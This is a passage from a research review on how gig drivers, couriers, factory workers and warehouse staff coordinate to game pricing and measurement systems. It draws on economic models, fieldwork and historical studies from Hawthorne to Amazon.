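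The preprint of *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* uses Reagan National as its reference case and examines fares there on 4 June, a few weeks after the WJLA report. The long surges in the morning and evening rush hours have an ordinary explanation, since trips take longer in traffic and fewer drivers are free. Short surges then recurred every 30 to 40 minutes between 7 pm and 3 am. They lasted around 20 minutes and peaked at about $10.

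Changes in passenger numbers did not explain the short surges well. The researchers estimated demand from the seats on arriving aircraft and compared it with the surge fee. Even at the best-matching time lag, the correlation that evening was only 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match, and on other days it was at most about 0.39. Fares for Uber Black, the premium service, hardly surged. The researchers concluded that changes in the supply of drivers caused the short surges, or at least contributed strongly to them.

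However, the fares fit the drivers' account only loosely. The median gap between landings was two minutes, so drivers could use a landing as a cue to switch off their apps, but landings alone couldn't produce a cycle of 30 to 40 minutes. Drivers also said they went offline for a minute or two, while the surges lasted about 20 minutes. The surges may have outlasted the log-offs, but fare data can't show whether they did.

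For the other routes, the researchers had to separate surges from ordinary changes in fares. They divided the surge fee by the base cost of the trip, so that a $5 surge on a $20 trip counted as 0.25, and measured how this figure changed from one minute to the next. They then sorted the changes statistically into three groups:

- minutes in which nothing changed;
- small changes, following a narrow bell curve, which reflect base costs drifting with traffic;
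- large, sudden changes, following a wide bell curve, which reflect the surge fee.

For each route, the weight of the wide curve shows how much surges contribute to the price changes, and its spread shows how strong the surges are.

Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai, and two in New York City, resembled Reagan National on both measures. All had repeated short surges, often in the evening. San Francisco's airport had strong but relatively few surges, while Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surge activity.

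Schröder and colleagues regard the resemblance as supporting evidence of log-offs, but acknowledge that it doesn't show that drivers caused every surge. They had no data on how many drivers were online. They used the same fares to select the similar cities and to confirm the similarity, so the confirmation was not an independent test. They had only one location where reporters had confirmed log-offs, and in the preprint they found no clear dividing line between places with and without possible artificial surges. It is therefore unknown how often the same pattern appears when drivers are not coordinating.

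Fares can also rise and fall repeatedly without collusion. Yu and colleagues mention a model by Freund and van Ryzin in which a pricing system with only a high and a low price makes driver supply swing back and forth. Tripathy describes a similar loop in which a shortage triggers a surge, the surge reduces the shortage, and the software returns to the normal fare, which brings the shortage back.

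Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers at one location, and the simulated fares looked much like those at Reagan National. But they programmed the drivers to maximise their joint earnings and to stay offline for no more than 20 minutes. The simulation therefore shows how fares could look if drivers coordinated successfully, but not that real drivers would manage it. The similar length of the surges is weak evidence of coordination because the time limit was built in.

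### Who gains from a log-off

Both drivers in the two-driver game earn more if they log off together. Yu and colleagues model a large number of drivers over time and reach a different result. The software in their model can change fares only gradually. All drivers log off when the fare drops to a lower limit and return when it has climbed to an upper one. The software then starts cutting the fare because many drivers are suddenly available, and the cycle repeats when the fare reaches the lower limit.

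Simple numbers can illustrate one of their examples. One driver and five potential passengers arrive each minute. Passengers' willingness to pay, after subtracting a base payment that covers the driver's costs, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without log-offs, the software would keep the price at 0.8, which one passenger in five accepts, so there is one passenger for every driver. With log-offs, the price rises from 0.3 to 0.9 over six minutes while no drivers are online, then falls back to 0.3 over the next six.

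Twelve drivers arrive and twelve passengers travel during each cycle, the same as without log-offs. But more than two-thirds of the passengers travel when the price is below 0.6, because low prices attract more of them. The average price is 0.525, about a third less than 0.8. Drivers also wait longer.

The cycle can nevertheless be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A driver who stays online while the others are off must accept a low price, so waiting offline with the others is better. Yu and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently dense market, drivers earn less in total under every stable cycle of this kind than they would under steady prices. Passengers who get a ride may pay less on average, but in the example no rides are available half the time.

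The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when drivers return. In the two-driver game, returning drivers find passengers before the fare falls, while in the price-cycle model most of them return to a falling price. A short burst of passengers from a landed plane seems closer to the game, and a busy city centre late in the evening seems closer to the price-cycle model. Neither study measured the earnings of real drivers who logged off, so the drivers' statement that "everyone" gets the surge is still the main evidence that logging off together raises their earnings.

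Tripathy models how passengers respond to both price and waiting time. A later version of the model appeared in a 2023 article with Bai and Heese. The drivers share their earnings equally and keep as many drivers online as they can without ending the surge. They gain from collusion when passengers are moderately sensitive to waiting. Passengers who hardly mind waiting are put off more by the higher fare, and if passengers strongly dislike waiting, the shortage itself drives too many away. Tripathy expects moderate sensitivity to be more common where people have few alternatives, such as at airports and concert venues.

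The platform may also gain, since it takes a share of the higher fares. Tripathy's equations imply that if drivers receive the same percentage of normal and surge fares, any log-off that raises their total earnings also raises the platform's profit, because both depend on total fare revenue. The interests of drivers and the platform diverge when drivers receive a larger share of surge fares, as in the dissertation's numerical example, where the share rises from 80% to 90%. Tripathy suggests that platforms' gains from log-offs may explain why they have not acted more forcefully against them. This is conjecture, and the model ignores passengers who leave for good after too many surges.

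### Caps, floors and freezes

According to Schröder and colleagues, Uber capped the surge at Reagan National after the reports from there. The cap explains why the short surges in June 2019 all peaked at about the same level, but the pattern continued despite it. The researchers argue that caps are not an effective remedy.

Their game shows why a cap on surge can fail. If demand doesn't react to price and there are 1.5 passengers on average, any cap below $6 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With 1.8 passengers, the cap would have to be about $2.20 to have the same effect, which is low enough to also remove most of the reason for surge pricing.

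When demand does react to price, a lower cap on the surge can even encourage log-offs. Suppose there are two passengers on average, and each extra dollar drives away the same 3% of demand. With a $10 cap, only one driver logs off. If both did, each would earn $14, but either could earn $15 by staying online while the other logged off. With a $5 cap, both log off, because the smaller surge drives fewer passengers away. Each then earns $12.75, compared with $12.50 for staying online alone.

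Yu and colleagues propose a price floor, which keeps fares from falling so low that drivers prefer to wait offline. As a rule of thumb, they set it at the price where demand is twice its normal level. In their example the floor is 0.6, well above the 0.3 at which drivers log off. They prove that the floor removes stable cycles in their model, but do not report that any platform has adopted one.

Tripathy considers two other remedies. One is a freeze period that locks drivers out for a set time after they log off, so they may miss the surge they created. It costs the platform nothing directly, but a long freeze would also penalise drivers who logged off to eat or refuel. The other is a bonus for drivers who stay online after a trip, large enough to match what they would earn by colluding.

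Whether a bonus is worth paying depends on total revenue. Suppose that without collusion there are 100 trips an hour at $10 each, and drivers receive 80% of the fares, so the platform keeps $200 an hour. Under collusion the fare rises to $15, and drivers receive 90%.

| Trips an hour under collusion | Drivers' earnings under collusion | Platform's earnings under collusion | Bonus needed per trip | Platform's earnings with the bonus |
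|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $810 | $90 | $0.10 | $190 |
| 70 | $945 | $105 | $1.45 | $55 |

With 60 trips, a ten-cent bonus prevents collusion cheaply. With 70, collusion still costs the platform $95 an hour, but preventing it with a bonus would cost more.

### Separating drivers' pay from passengers' fares

Drivers gain from logging off together only if they receive the higher fare, and companies have changed how surge pricing affects driver pay more than once. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) compares two ways of paying drivers for a surge. A multiplicative surge multiplies the fare, so a long trip earns a larger bonus than a short one. An additive surge adds a fixed amount to any trip. Uber revised its driver surge around that time to make earnings more dependable. Additive payments reduce the incentive to choose long trips, but drivers can still log off together to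 obtain the fixed amount.

A greater change came when Uber stopped paying drivers a set share of the fare. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened in the United Kingdom. Uber at first based fares on distance and time and kept 20%, later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced a system in London that varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay independently. Both depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid. Since December 2024 the app has shown them Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

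This can weaken the incentive to log off. If drivers received only half of the $10 surge in the stag hunt, their maximum surge would effectively be $5. Each would earn $11.25 if they all logged off together, but a driver who stayed online alone would earn $11.67, so the agreement would become a prisoner's dilemma. Drivers would also find it harder to judge whether a log-off had worked. But a platform short of drivers still has to offer them something to come online, and if that offer rises when they hold out, they still have some incentive to log off. Binns and colleagues did not study log-offs, so we can't tell from their data whether the new system reduced them.

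They did find, from 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024, that the change was costly for most of those drivers. In the year after it, average hourly pay was lower and Uber's median share was higher, with its share reaching 50% on some trips. Drivers also spent more unpaid time waiting for work and could no longer predict a trip's pay from similar past trips. The drivers may not be typical, because they volunteered their data through a group that campaigns for gig workers, but the records came from Uber's own systems.

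It has also become harder for drivers to infer one passenger's fare from another's, whatever the cause. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft* cites a Consumer Reports investigation that found Uber and Lyft routinely charged customers different prices for the same route at roughly the same time. On one route in Minneapolis the difference was 50%. The companies attributed the findings to market conditions and said they don't personalise base fares.

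Most of the theory of log-offs assumes that drivers know how the software sets prices. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) points out that the models also assume perfectly rational drivers, and that the field studies never varied what drivers were told about the pricing rule. Secrecy might make a log-off harder to plan, since drivers would no longer know what triggers higher pay, but it might also give them more reason to try. Zalmanson told Youn that drivers sometimes game the system to regain a sense of control when it seems opaque and bad for their pay.

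## Interviews and fieldwork on how drivers and couriers organise

Researchers have interviewed drivers and couriers, read their group chats and sat with them between orders. They wanted to learn why drivers at an airport trusted one another to switch off their apps together and why drivers elsewhere never try, which fare records can't show. The researchers found some very close groups, but also many workers who trade tips and complaints without ever acting together.

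### How many workers take part

The broadest figures come from International Labour Organization surveys conducted between 2017 and 2023, which Williams and Rani combine with earlier research in *Resilience through resistance* (2026). About 8.9% of app-based taxi drivers and 3.4% of delivery workers had taken part in a coordinated action. The question covered protests, memorials and logging out of the app, so the share who had logged off to raise fares must be smaller, unless drivers did not report it.

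About 28.4% of the drivers and 33.3% of the delivery workers belonged to a Facebook, WhatsApp or similar group about platform work, and about four in five members exchanged messages several times a week. Drivers were three times as likely to belong to a group as to have joined an action, and delivery workers ten times as likely, so having a way to communicate is not enough to get workers to act together.

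Participation also varied widely between countries. A third of the taxi drivers surveyed in Morocco had joined a coordinated action, as had 28.6% in Chile, compared with 1% in Lebanon, 0.5% in Mexico and none in Uganda. Williams and Rani attribute the differences to labour relations and culture. Ride-hailing apps work in broadly similar ways everywhere, so the software alone is unlikely to explain these differences.

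These low figures are compatible with frequent protests, because a few dozen drivers can be enough to hold one. The Leeds Index, a database of platform workers' protests, recorded more than 1,938 in 57 countries from 2017 to 2022. In an earlier count, up to January 2020, log-offs made up 38% of protests. Workers who took part mostly wanted higher pay, and about two-thirds of them told the ILO that they had not yet achieved their aims.

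### The base camps of Jakarta

Some of the most close-knit groups of drivers are in Jakarta, where motorbike-taxi drivers work for the apps Gojek and Grab. *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (Qadri, 2023) describes fieldwork with 30 driver communities there in 2019 and 2020. Qadri spent three to four hours at each community's base camp, met five to 15 drivers at each interview, and joined drivers at weddings and dinners and on ambulance escorts.

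A base camp is a shelter that drivers set up themselves, either a solid structure or just a blanket and a banner by the road. Drivers rest and charge their phones there, and visit even on days when they aren't working. The communities elect officers and pool money for insurance. When an ambulance carries a driver or a driver's relative, members ride ahead to clear traffic. On late jobs, drivers share their live location with the whole camp, and somebody calls if they stop moving for too long.

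App drivers formed the groups partly for protection. Traditional motorbike-taxi drivers, who worked from fixed ranks, clashed violently with the app drivers who were taking their customers. From 2016, app drivers who had got to know each other while waiting for orders formed WhatsApp groups and then began meeting in person. Over the next two years they negotiated agreements with the drivers at the ranks.

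The apps also gave drivers less reason to keep outsiders away. At a rank, each new member competed for the same local passengers. An app driver can receive orders anywhere in the city, so a newcomer to the camp is less of a rival, and a friend in a distant neighbourhood is useful. The largest umbrella organisations have brought together 40 to 50 communities.

The camps provide much of what collusion requires in theory, including repeated contact and a way to coordinate. A live location shared for safety could also reveal who kept working during a log-off. But Qadri does not report drivers using locations this way, and finds that their bonds did not form through making demands on the companies. Drivers expected little from Gojek or Grab and turned to one another. A group can therefore be close, well organised and able to observe its members without using any of this against the app.

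Mutual aid may even benefit the platforms. Pooled insurance spreads risk among drivers, much as side contracts do in Holmström and Milgrom's model, and covers some costs an employer might otherwise bear. *Drivers of Disruption* (Qadri, 2022), a thesis based on the same fieldwork, describes workers' relationships as a scaffolding for the platforms' growth.

### Learning how the app works

Drivers and couriers also work out together how the software assigns orders. Williams and Rani summarise *Seeing like a driver* (Qadri and D'Ignazio, 2022), a study of six driver communities in Jakarta. Drivers experimented, compared notes, and used weather forecasts and the location history on their phones to predict where orders would appear. This helps them earn more without necessarily harming the platform, which also wants drivers close to customers.

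Bonini and Treré (2024), in *Algorithms of Resistance*, followed food couriers in Italy and worked with researchers in China, India, Spain and Mexico. Some of the Italian couriers kept audio diaries in the summer of 2020. One, whom they call Stefano, started delivering for Deliveroo in Livorno during the first COVID-19 lockdown and earned almost €300 in a week. A month later he was earning less. One Saturday he forgot to cancel a shift, and from then on the app offered him only quiet hours. Couriers in a local WhatsApp group explained that his reliability score had fallen from 100% to 98%, and one taught him how to cancel without losing points.

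Stefano said that he would have quit without the group. Such a group reduces turnover, which in theory makes later agreements easier to sustain. But what members learn from the group may be wrong. Bonini and Treré point out that Stefano learned how the couriers imagined the algorithm worked.

Drivers in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta went further in deceiving the software, but mostly as individuals. Mustika and Savirani, in *'Ghost Accounts,' 'Joki Accounts' and 'Account Therapy'*, base their account on interviews, focus groups and conversations during rides, with part of the fieldwork in July and August 2020. Gojek drivers there distinguished accounts that received orders easily from "cold" and "mute" ones that received few or hardly any. They tried to improve their chances in three main ways:

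- They installed unofficial versions of the app that falsified their location, so that the software treated a driver sitting at home as working.
- They paid an experienced driver to restore a weak account by working under it for about a week, which one such driver did for $18.
- They worked under a second account, often rented from someone else for about $43 a month.

Drivers shared their know-how through an open Telegram group with more than 28,000 members from around Indonesia, which circulated unofficial apps and news of company policy. But each driver who installed one of these apps took the risk alone. Gojek told those it caught to remove the app within seven days or lose their bonuses, and it closed their accounts if they held out for another 21 days. Mustika and Savirani report that Gojek often detected violations quickly, although it usually needed some time to recognise a new version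 of an app. The tricks brought drivers a little more money but did not significantly change their relationship with the company.

Some tricks did need a partner. Drivers in small teams asked friends to order rides from the exact spot where the drivers were waiting. If the software sent the fake order to a different driver nearby, it could hurt that driver's account, and drivers who had experienced this despised the practice. Cooperation within the team therefore harmed other workers as well as the company.

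Account rental became harder when Gojek introduced face checks. Buying an account was no longer enough, because the user now needed an arrangement with its original owner. One driver was left with three accounts he could no longer use. The practice continued, but the checks favoured people with a lasting relationship to the owner, such as a driver who worked under her husband's account at weekends.

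### Deals with customers

On many platforms, customers do much of the supervising. They rate each job, and the software uses the ratings to assign future work and remove workers. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) compares a ride-hailing platform with an online marketplace for freelancers, both under pseudonyms. Over three years, Cameron worked as a driver in a large US city and conducted 107 interviews with 63 drivers. Rahman conducted 59 interviews with freelancers and 18 with their clients, and the marketplace provided the messages from 200 projects.

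Workers on both platforms had the most room to resist before a task and the least afterwards. Before a pick-up, the passenger knew little and couldn't yet give a rating. Drivers phoned ahead to find out the destination, listened for signs of a bad temper, and persuaded passengers to cancel so that the cancellation would not count against the driver. Once the passenger was in the car, drivers had fewer options. Some ended the trip in the app shortly before the destination, losing part of the fare to avoid a bad rating. After the ride, they could only give the passenger a low rating in return or appeal to the company. Mass log-offs fit this pattern, since drivers log off when no passenger is in the car.

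Most of these tactics required no help from other workers, but freelancers sometimes made deals with clients. One offered a low price if the client promised a perfect rating. Another had spent more than 20 hours on a phone app that still didn't work, and the client threatened a bad rating. The freelancer refunded eight hours' pay, the client gave five stars, and the freelancer then handed over the unfinished code.

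This is vertical collusion, because the client acts as the platform's supervisor and files a false report in return for a favour. The false rating did the client no harm, but it might seriously harm the next client who trusts it. In Tirole's theory, a long relationship helps a supervisor and a worker keep such a bargain. These two had never worked together before, so they exchanged favours in steps instead, and the freelancer still held the code when the client gave the rating.

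Williams and Rani cite a similar arrangement from a study based on interviews with 12 Chinese couriers. Some couriers cooperated with restaurants on fake orders, which raised their order counts and earned them delivery fees.

Human employees can also bend the rules for couriers. Bonini and Treré reproduce a chat from December 2020 in which a courier for the delivery company Glovo objected to an order for 94 kg of bottled water. The dispatcher offered a bonus, then offered to reassign the order. At another company, Foodora, dispatchers could count a difficult delivery as two. These dispatchers are intermediaries, like the warehouse managers who can excuse idle time. Couriers would have reason to stay on good terms with them, though neither example involves a courier repaying the favour.

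### Why complaints seldom lead to action

In *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, Walker, Fleming and Berti (2021) asked why app workers so rarely dissent collectively. They interviewed 21 Uber drivers in Australia between December 2016 and March 2017. They also read 2,183 posts from UberPeople.net, the drivers' forum, selected for words that suggested discontent or protest. Even in this material they found little organised resistance. One interviewee doubted that many drivers really knew each other, and another had never been in contact with any other driver.

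Most drivers were resigned to low pay and didn't believe that acting together would raise it. One forum user predicted that a planned strike would fail because "there will be some drivers making some extra on the surge". The models of log-offs include the same incentive to defect.

Walker and colleagues put much of the blame on management by algorithm. Drivers had no manager to confront, and support staff sent standard replies. Many came to see the software's rules as neutral facts and looked for ways around them, for example by taking a longer route when the fare was fixed in advance but their pay depended on distance. The researchers connect this to "biopower", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for power that works through people's everyday lives and apparently free choices.

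The study of Australian drivers shows that they were resigned and isolated more clearly than it shows why. Many drove for Uber on the side or soon left, and the law treated them as independent businesses that could not bargain collectively. Each of these would discourage organising under a human manager too, and the study has no comparison group to separate their effects from the algorithm's. Jakarta's drivers also work under an algorithm but are far from isolated. Like the Australians, though, they expected little from the companies.

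### What holds a group together

The groups that achieve most tend to have somewhere to meet. Those in Jakarta meet at base camps, and the drivers at Reagan National met in a car park. A forum reaches many more people, but the Australian one, with more than 400,000 posts about the country's cities, did not produce a lasting organisation.

Helping one another builds trust before anyone has to give up earnings for the group. A driver in Chile told the ILO's interviewers about sending an agreed code to a WhatsApp group when a passenger seemed dangerous. The other members then followed the trip by GPS. People who have watched over each other in this way have some evidence of who keeps a promise, much more than an anonymous reader of a forum has.

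A shared grievance gives the group a reason to act, although low pay alone rarely seems to be enough. Williams and Rani report that in October 2021 a woman in New Delhi attempted suicide after the software of Urban Company, a home-services app, blocked her account. A video of the incident spread through WhatsApp groups, and women who worked for the app held sit-ins and marches. The company eventually accepted 12 of their 13 demands.

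It also retaliated. Some of the women stopped receiving work even though their accounts still appeared active, and managers joined WhatsApp groups to identify members. Large groups are vulnerable to this kind of monitoring. The 28,000 people in the Indonesian Telegram group could spread a trick quickly, but anyone from Gojek could read it too. A small group that admits only people its members know can keep a plan secret, but it reaches few workers.

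There is little evidence that groups punish members who go against them. The clearest example comes from the Australian forum, where one user ridiculed a driver who urged others to work longer hours, mockingly praising his 17-hour days and empty flat. Other drivers defended him, and the ridicule did not stop him from working. Qadri describes driver communities in Jakarta with rules and elected officers, but no case of a community punishing a member for taking orders. A driver who fell out with a base camp could lose its insurance and emergency help, and that risk might be enough of a deterrent, but this is an inference from what the camps provide and nobody has tested it.

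### Whom the researchers met

Researchers often find workers through the groups they want to study, which makes organised workers look more common than they are.

| Study | How the researchers found workers | Whom they probably missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qadri | At base camps, at first through the contacts of a research assistant whose parent drove for Gojek | Drivers who belong to no community |
| Bonini and Treré | Through dozens of couriers' WhatsApp groups, then through friends of the first interviewees | Couriers outside these circles |
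| Walker and colleagues | Through advertisements on the forum and in Facebook groups | Drivers who use neither |
| Cameron and Rahman | About half the drivers through ride-hailing, the rest through advertisements and acquaintances | Drivers who are seldom on the road |
| Williams and Rani | Taxi and delivery workers at places such as taxi stands, airports and restaurants | Workers who wait elsewhere or have less than three months' experience |

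The bias affects the studies differently. Qadri can show how a base camp works, but not what share of Jakarta's drivers has one. Walker and colleagues recruited drivers who were already in touch with others online and still found isolation, so Australian drivers as a whole may have been even more isolated. Cameron asked drivers to recommend other drivers for interviews, but this worked badly because most didn't know any.

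The ILO surveys come closest to a cross-section, but there was no list of platform workers from which to draw a random sample. Interviewers who approach people at taxi stands will meet many who talk to colleagues every day, which could make the participation figures too high. But workers who fear losing their accounts may deny having taken part, which would make the figures too low.

Published accounts may leave out some successful methods. Bonini and Treré discussed with the couriers which tactics to publish and which to keep hidden to protect the workers. Describing a tactic is safer if the company has already blocked it.

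## Output norms and rate gaming in factories and warehouses

Workers coordinated against measurement long before employers used software to measure them. In his 1903 paper *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor recalled hearing an experienced twelve-year-old golf caddy instruct a keen newcomer. The boy explained that caddies were paid by the hour, so the faster they went, the less they earned, and warned that the other boys would beat the newcomer if he went too fast.

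Taylor called this "systematic soldiering", meaning slow work that people settle on because of their relations with others rather than an ordinary wish to take it easy. He didn't think the caddies' version was very serious, because their employer knew about it and could easily stop it. He worried more about workshops where men worked slowly to hide from their employer how fast a job could be done.

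Like the caddies, factory workers had punishments for anyone who broke the group's agreement. Researchers have rarely found such punishments among drivers and couriers. Factory workers also shared a room all day and could see what their neighbours produced, so an agreement among them was much more likely to hold than one among strangers on a forum.

### The Bank Wiring Observation Room

The Hawthorne Works, outside Chicago, made telephone equipment and had 29,000 employees in 1927. Its managers and a group of academics ran a series of studies there between 1924 and 1932. The last study began in November 1931 and lasted about six months. The researchers watched 14 men assemble switching equipment. Nine men wired the terminals, three soldered the connections and two inspected the result. The researchers moved the men into a separate room with an observer but did not otherwise change their work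 or pay. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson published the full account in *Management and the Worker* (1939).

The department pooled its piecework earnings, so in principle more output meant more pay for everyone. But the men regarded two finished units a day, or about 6,600 connections, as a proper day's work, below the company's target of about 7,300. They called a man who went well beyond the norm a "rate-buster". One who fell well short was a "chiseler", because he shared in pay that the others had earned. Either could expect ridicule or a "bing", a hard punch on the upper arm. The men also despised "squealers", who told a supervisor things that could hurt a colleague.

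The men also manipulated their output records. Each man reported his own output, and some reported less than they had done on good days and more on bad ones so that the record looked steady. They also claimed allowances for time lost to stoppages beyond their control. The group chief, their immediate supervisor, was supposed to check these claims, but he mostly let them pass even though he knew many were exaggerated. The men's horizontal collusion therefore depended on mild vertical collusion with their supervisor. Roethlisberger and Dickson remarked that orders passed down to workers had authority behind them, but nothing forced anyone to pass information back up.

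According to *The Real "Hawthorne Effect"* (Brannigan and Zwerman, 2001), the company's senior executives almost suppressed the book because it claimed that managers in the bank wiring shop could barely control output, let alone judge what level was appropriate.

The men said that if they produced more, the company would cut the piece rate or lay people off. Roethlisberger and Dickson noted that none of the men had experienced a rate cut, and concluded that the norm had more to do with the group's social life than with economic calculation. That inference is weaker than it looks, because if a norm succeeds in preventing rate cuts, the people who follow it will never experience one. Also, in the winter of 1931–32, deep in the Depression, the men hardly needed personal experience to fear that the work would run out.

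The bank wiring room is also a counterexample to the "Hawthorne effect", the supposed tendency of people to work harder when they know that someone is studying them. Brannigan and Zwerman note that the men there kept to their norm in front of an observer and showed no such effect. They add that later critics of the Hawthorne research mostly reanalysed a different study, of a few young women assembling telephone relays, and ignored the rest.

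Group pressure in the relay room favored higher output. The company paid the women according to the output of their small group, which rose from about 50 relays an hour to between 60 and 70. When two operators seemed to be holding back, the company sent them back to the shop floor. One of their replacements, a 15-year-old whose father and brother faced unemployment, urged the others to produce more, and everyone in the room earned more as a result. The company changed the pay system, the breaks, the supervision and the members of the group during the study, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the increase. But the two rooms at least show that a close group doesn't always restrict output. It depends on whether the members expect to keep what they gain from extra effort.

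### What one fast worker gives away

The sociologist Donald Roy operated a drill in an American machine shop from November 1944 to August 1945 without telling the managers or the other workers that he was studying them. He described an output norm there in *Un sociologue à l'usine*, the French edition of his main papers. His article *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* appeared in 1952.

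The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed 85 cents an hour. On jobs with a good price, operators worked until they had earned the equivalent of $1.25 an hour and then stopped, however much of the shift was left. Roy called this quota restriction. On jobs where they saw no chance of reaching the quota, they worked slowly and collected the guaranteed wage, which he called goldbricking. An operator could goldbrick alone, but the $1.25 quota needed everyone's cooperation. A colleague explained to Roy that if he turned in $1.50 an hour on a certain job, the engineers who set the prices would time the job again the next day and halve the price, and he would be back at 85 cents.

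We can work out from these figures who would gain by breaking the quota. Over an eight-hour shift, an operator at the quota earns $10, while one who turns in $1.50 an hour earns $12. After the price has halved, the faster operator's pieces bring in only 75 cents an hour, so the operator gets the guaranteed wage of $6.80 a shift, which is $3.20 less than at the quota. If the engineers take ten shifts to notice, the fast operator has gained $20 by then and loses it all a little over six shifts later. Anyone who expects to stay on the job for more than about 16 shifts therefore earns more by keeping to the quota, even without pressure from colleagues.

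Someone who plans to leave sooner gains overall, but every other operator on the job loses $3.20 a shift and gains nothing. Restricting output is therefore a collective problem, because a single fast worker reveals what is possible and the employer can then demand it of everyone. In the couriers' game, the other courier has to notice the cheating and punish it. Here the employer does the punishing, and it affects the operators who kept to the output norm as well as the one who broke it.

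The calculation leaves out the extra effort and treats one job as if it never ended, whereas Roy moved between jobs. Still, it suggests that a group would most need to watch newcomers and people about to leave. In both Taylor's story and Roy's, an experienced worker warns a newcomer. The calculation also shows that a slow employer gives workers more reason to defect, because the break-even point is always about 1.6 times the number of shifts that the engineers need to react.

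The operators Roy worked with during the Second World War restricted output even though American factories were short of labour. Fear of unemployment may have strengthened the norm at Hawthorne, but it can't have been necessary for such a norm to exist. But this evidence is one man's notes from one shop, so it can't show how common such quotas were.

### Help from the tool store and the foreman

Operators also needed help from people who did not share their piece rate. In a 1954 paper, *Efficiency and the Fix*, Roy described how the men who issued tools, set up machines, inspected pieces and recorded working time helped operators get around management's rules. The official record of a job depended partly on these men. When managers tightened the procedures, for example by restricting access to the tool store, production slowed, and the store's attendants soon went back to quietly giving operators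 what they needed. This help harmed the company less than one might expect, because some of the broken rules hindered the work.

Thirty years after Roy, Michael Burawoy worked for ten months as a machine operator in the same factory, by then owned by a multinational corporation, and described the experience in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators called reaching their target "making out", and they earned a bonus for anything above 100% of the official standard. According to passages quoted in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), some operators were satisfied with 125%, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140%, "the ceiling imposed and recognized by all participants". Operators who finished more pieces than the ceiling allowed saved the surplus for a bad day, much as the men at Hawthorne had evened out their reports. New workers, including Burawoy, learned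 the limits from their colleagues. Foremen helped operators make out and took part in restricting output.

Workers in the same plant kept to an output ceiling three decades apart, under different owners, which suggests that the pay system sustained it more than any particular group of friends did. A foreman who wants to meet a production schedule has little reason to expose an arrangement that delivers 125% to 140% on most days. The price engineers, rather than the foreman, would have liked to know how much more was possible.

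Burawoy, a Marxist, was more interested in why the operators worked so hard to reach 140% than in why they stopped there. He thought neither threats nor the extra money fully explained it. Making out had become a game that relieved boredom and gave a sense of achievement, and he caught himself "spontaneously cooperating with management". He argued that by playing the game, workers also accepted its rules, including that the factory owner kept most of what their extra effort produced. This theory was the starting point for Cheon and Erickson's study of Amazon.

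### Sixteen workers from sixteen warehouses

Cheon and Erickson studied whether warehouse workers still play games of this kind when software tracks their every scan. Starting in September 2020, Cheon read two Reddit forums and a Discord channel run by Amazon workers, at first for two or three hours a week. In the autumn of 2021 and the early summer of 2022, she read them for at least 20 hours a week. She also collected a year's posts from each community and the 2,500 posts with the most replies.

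The interviews lasted 81 minutes on average. Six of the 16 interviewees had worked as pickers, six as stowers (who put goods on the shelves) and four as packers. They had been at Amazon for six months to five years, and 13 were in their twenties. Many others Cheon approached refused. Some didn't believe she was independent of Amazon, and most mentioned a non-disclosure agreement or said they had no energy to talk.

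The tracking system measured much more than the rate and idle time that managers discussed with workers. Every item, shelf, container and badge had a barcode, and an internal app could show the history of any location, including who had put things in and taken them out. The software also computed the average time a stower took to scan and shelve an item. One worker said packers should need no more than five seconds to fold a box. Some workers didn't know the system existed until a manager told them their rate or a colleague explained it.

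### Tricks with the scanner

The workers had many tricks, as they called them, for improving these figures. Some changed which tasks they did. A picker could log out to get rid of a route whose items were badly scattered, or start with a large order of chocolate bars to build up a high rate before picking bulky popcorn machines. Others changed the order of their scans. A stower with ten copies of a book was supposed to scan one, shelve it, scan the shelf and start again, but he scanned a single copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved all ten at once.

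Workers could stretch a break by a minute or so because the software timed it from the last scan before the break to the first one after it. A worker prepared two items so that each needed only a final scan, then scanned one when the break started and the other afterwards. The table lists the main tricks. Their effects on the work are partly inferred from how each trick operates, because Cheon and Erickson had no company data to measure them.

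| Trick | Effect on the record | Likely effect on the work | Needs a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging out to lose a scattered route | Higher rate | Another picker gets the slow route | No |
| Picking quick items first | Higher rate early in the shift | Bulky items wait | No |
| Scanning one copy of a book ten times | Lower average time per item | Saves time, but corrupts the stock record if the worker miscounts | No |
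| Printing barcodes and scanning them in one place | Higher rate | Saves walking, but a scan no longer shows that anyone was at the shelf | No |
| Leaving one scan until after the break | Break looks shorter | A little less working time | No |
| Opening a menu screen before leaving the station | Absence doesn't count as idle time | A few minutes' absence | No |
| Clocking in by phone with a false location | Full attendance | Paid time without work | No |
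| Asking a neighbour to stow an item | No idle period | Costs the neighbour about half a minute | Yes |

Several of these tricks aren't strictly metric gaming, because they make the work faster. Putting ten books on a shelf together saves time, and the better score reflects that. But scans also record what is on each shelf for the online store, as well as measuring the worker. One interviewee said that Amazon regarded mismatches between its internal stock records and its online store as its biggest issue. A worker who scans carelessly to raise their score can make those records wrong, and the error may surface only when a customer orders an eleventh book that isn't there.

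The pickers and stowers used their tricks to raise their measured output, each for his or her own benefit, whereas Roy's factory operators held theirs below what they could do. Cheon and Erickson report that workers are disciplined for missing the standard but get no piecework bonus for beating it, so a worker has reason to stay safely above it. If a company sets its standards by what workers achieve, everyone who inflates a score makes the next target harder for the rest, which is the kind of behavior Hawthorne workers punished by punching the offender on the arm.

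### A scan for a neighbour

Only one of the tricks clearly needs two people. A friend hid a stower's absence by scanning and shelving one item for him, which took about 30 seconds, including the walk there and back. The stower said they did "stuff like that for each other".

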